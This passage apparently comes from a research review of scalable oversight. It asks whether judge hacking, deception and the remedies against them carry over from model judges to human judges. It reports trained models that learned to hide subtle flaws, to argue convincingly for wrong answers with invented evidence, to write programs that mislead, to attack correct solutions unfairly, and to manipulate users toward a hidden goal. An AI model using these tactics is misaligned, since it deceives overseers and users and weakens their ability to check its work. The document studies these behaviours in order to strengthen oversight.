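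Say the judge accepts half of the other wrong answers. The developer keeps the accepted answers, trains on them and repeats. Among wrong answers, the odds of finding the phrase change in each round:

new odds = old odds × (acceptance rate with the phrase / acceptance rate without it)

Here the odds that a wrong answer contains the phrase double every round, because 1 / 0.5 = 2. The share of wrong answers containing it rises from 0.1% at the start to 51% after ten rounds and 97% after fifteen. By then the model judge accepts almost all wrong answers, even though the tenants reject nearly all of them.

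That experiment would exaggerate the danger to people. If an argument instead fooled tenants but not the model, the experiment would hide a danger, because the argument would become rarer in each round and the experimenter would never see it.

Drawing several answers and keeping the one the judge rates highest is a way to check for judge hacking that takes less compute than training. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports that choosing from ten answers was enough to reveal judge hacking in some cases. However, ten answers would include the one-in-a-thousand phrase only about 1% of the time. Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, add that training can gradually teach a model to behave in ways it almost never would have at first.

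### Errors that more judging cannot remove

Collecting more verdicts helps only with random errors. If nine people judge a question independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. But if seven in ten people share a false belief about the question, the majority of nine is wrong 90% of the time.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, treats an oversight method as a procedure that asks questions of people whose answers vary. A safe procedure has to ask often enough to overcome the noise in their answers and has to withstand people's systematic errors. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that debate training had produced a safe system. The argument requires separate limits on people's systematic errors about reality and on the simulated judge's systematic errors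 about people, and a judge that imitated people perfectly would satisfy only the second.

Recursive debate, which breaks a hard question into smaller claims until a person can check one directly, is especially vulnerable to systematic human error, because a dishonest debater may need only one claim that people reliably get wrong. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2026 in which Voudouris and colleagues found that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and argued that varied juries might reduce the risk.

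A result obtained with a model judge could carry over to people in three senses:

- The same answers fool both.
- The same training pressure produces errors in both, though perhaps through different answers.
- The same remedy helps both.

One of these can be true without the others. For example, a model rewarded for approval might learn to mislead whichever judge it is trained against, a weakened model or a person, but with tricks that work only on that kind of judge.

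### Whether the same answers fool both

The first direct test dates from 2024. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used two OpenAI models of very different sizes and school mathematics problems with known answers. The larger model, the prover, wrote solutions. The smaller one, the verifier, was about a thousandth of its size and scored them. Training ran in rounds:

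1. The verifier learned to score right solutions above wrong ones.
2. The prover practised two roles. In the helpful role, it earned most for right solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earned most for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.
3. The researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's training material and began the next round.

Early sneaky solutions were often nonsense, while later ones were sensible except for a small hidden flaw. In one example, two flatmates have to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons when three would be enough.

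People also found the later sneaky solutions harder to mark correctly, but this result comes from a pilot that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Ten contractors had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could explain the decline in accuracy. However, their accuracy did not change significantly between rounds on solutions from a prover that had no assigned role and was rewarded only on the verifier's score, which is some evidence against tiredness. Neither result is secure with so few people.

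In a larger study from October 2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had two AIs debate detective stories with known culprits, each accusing a different suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias in the judge. The four versions relied on an early framing of the case, faulty logic, professional-sounding jargon or length. Six language models judged each rewritten debate. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version.

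Each of 369 people judged one of the resulting debates. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the slanted side by 8.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2. If half of all judges would blame a suspect after the plain debate, about 59% would do so after a version slanted towards blame. The right and wrong sides received the slanted style equally often, so the shift doesn't reflect any advantage of being right. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7 to 11 points, but the study was too small to confirm an effect for any one of them.

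Some speeches that sway a model therefore sway people too. The study can't establish that model judges are good at picking out such speeches, because Liu and colleagues did not show people the versions that failed the screening, which might have worked just as well. The screening was also lenient, since a version could pass even if five of the six models ignored the slant.

Other exploits almost certainly don't transfer to people. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model without a critic, fake comments from the judge appeared. A person who hadn't written them would find them absurd. So only some answers fool both a weakened judge and a person, and there is no good estimate of how many.

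### Whether the same training pressure produces errors in both

The best evidence about people comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models (7 billion parameters) with standard RLHF, without instructing them to deceive, and measured how often people accepted wrong answers before and after training.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering then had three minutes with the story to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. The study took 150 hours of human work.

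Live human verdicts would have cost too much, so Wen and colleagues used stand-ins to provide the reward. For the stories, they tried two models, one trained on the human verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected and the other on the public's preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they observed that their participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the stand-in approved any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

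| Task and stand-in | Wrong answers that people accepted | All human verdicts that were wrong | Change in human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, trained on verdicts | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Stories, trained on chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 |

The first column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the rise. The models' own accuracy barely improved. In the first row, total errors rose by much more than approval did. If the model's accuracy stayed exactly the same, people must also have rejected about 5 more right answers in every 100 answers they judged.

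People did not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs it wrote after training. The trained model argued for wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests that participants wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests.

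As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Flaws in the stand-ins, rather than training itself, therefore made the other models' wrong answers more misleading.

The programming stand-in was a crude rule with no language ability, but it imitated people well because it used the same shortcut they did. On ordinary programs, its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's verdicts. Training against the rule then produced programs that exploited people's use of the same shortcut.

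Judge hacking can therefore test whether a weakened judge mimics people. An experimenter would save answers at several points in training and have both the judge and fresh groups of people mark them. If both accept more and more wrong answers, they share a weakness, but if only the judge does, the training has exploited a fault peculiar to the model. The random-flip control would fail this test even if its accuracy matched people's, because the flips add nothing for training to exploit. The test finds only weaknesses that the judge has, so finding those that only people have requires training on people's own verdicts.

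The same pressure affects model judges. Zhou (2026) reports in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a model trained against its own verdicts, with no reference answer to check them against, learns to be more convincing without being more correct.

Debate changes who misleads the judge. Wells and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose solutions to competition mathematics problems and to criticise them, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposed solutions became more accurate throughout training. They were more accurate than without a critic, but less accurate than when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

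In the four-turn version, the judge's verdicts became much worse after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive terms. It often agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

Solutions could keep improving under such a bad judge because the training compared each attempt's reward with the average for the proposer's eight attempts at the same problem. If a judge accepts only 10% of right solutions but 2% of wrong ones, the right ones still earn higher rewards on average. A developer who measured only the accuracy of the solutions would miss that the judge was being hacked.

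Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate more than the judge. The critic gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, even if the criticism is unfair, and it speaks last. They saw the same pattern develop more slowly when the judge was as capable as the debaters. If they are right, a critic facing human judges would have the same incentive. But the experiment had no human judges and only one run per condition, so whether people would give way to the critic is unknown.

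This claim has the most support of the three. Training for approval produced answers that misled people in one set of experiments and model judges in several others. However, the size of the effect on a model judge cannot be used to estimate its size in people, because the studies used different tasks and mostly different kinds of exploit.

### Whether the same remedy helps both

The most encouraging result for weakened judges comes from the other half of the work by Kirchner and colleagues. They first trained a prover only to reach the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People given 45 seconds per solution graded them less accurately and more slowly than solutions from before the training.

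The helpful prover, which also had to convince the small verifier, did not have this problem. With each round, people judged its solutions more accurately and in less time. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as before training and much more often right, though the prover trained only for correctness was right more often still. These results come from the main human experiment, which was far better than the pilot and collected 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors, in random order and with right and wrong solutions balanced.

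A remedy developed against a small model therefore helped people, which surprised the researchers. The result depended on the verifier's size. Training became unstable and the solutions degenerated when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, while the solutions were accurate but hard to follow when it was as large as the prover. The verifier also learned from an answer key and was retrained in every round, unlike the fixed, untrained judges in most debate experiments. The contractors were non-experts only because their time was limited, since most adults can solve school mathematics problems if they have long enough.

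In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested another remedy on people and simulated users. An AI with a hidden goal tried to steer the user's decision, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in. A second AI, the warden, read the conversation and could privately warn the user. The researchers ran four scenarios with 120 people and 14 scenarios with language models as the users. They also included honest assistants, to see whether the warden discouraged users from following good advice.

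| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation succeeded, no warden | 65.4% | 34.7% |
| Manipulation succeeded, with warden | 30.4% | 12.3% |
| Success that honest assistants lost because of the warden | 8.6 points | 14.8 points |

The warden protected both people and simulated users from manipulation, but it also made both too suspicious of honest help. For every 10 points by which it reduced manipulation, honest assistants lost about 2.5 points with people and 6.6 with simulated users. A developer who relied on the simulated figures could therefore think the tradeoff was much worse for people than it was.

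Part of the difference comes from the extra scenarios and the wider range of models in the simulation, so Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulated users through the same four scenarios as people, with the same manipulator and warden. Without a warden, manipulation succeeded about as often on simulated users as on people in three of the four scenarios. The warden's effect matched only in the investment scenario. In the other three, simulated users facing a manipulator followed the warden's warnings far more closely than people did. No single model predicted people's decisions well, because each made nearly the same choice every time. Averaging over several models came closer. The researchers conclude that the simulation is useful for comparing wardens but can't replace an estimate of how easily people are manipulated.

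Even some comparisons between wardens may not carry over to people. In simulation, a warning with an explanation reduced manipulation by 23 points more than a bare notice of risk. Because the simulated users follow advice so closely, they may gain more from detailed advice than people would. The researchers have not yet tested this on people.

Remedies that work on staged failures may also not work on real ones. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activations. It had almost perfectly identified the flawed programs of a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on programs that had become misleading through ordinary training.

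People and models have differed most in how they respond to debate. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate corrected people's false beliefs but not Claude's. In a training experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, a critic kept the model judge reliable for longer, but no one has run a similar experiment with human judges.

Experiments with models give some support to the varied juries that Voudouris and colleagues propose. In panels of seven Claude judges, 16.5% of those in the minority with a right answer gave it up during discussion, while 8.6% of those in the minority with a wrong answer corrected it. In panels of seven that mixed models and personas, 11.1% gave up a right answer and 27.8% corrected a wrong one, so variety made discussion favour the truth. But the debaters in these experiments had not trained against the jury, and a debater that had might learn arguments that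 persuade most of its members.
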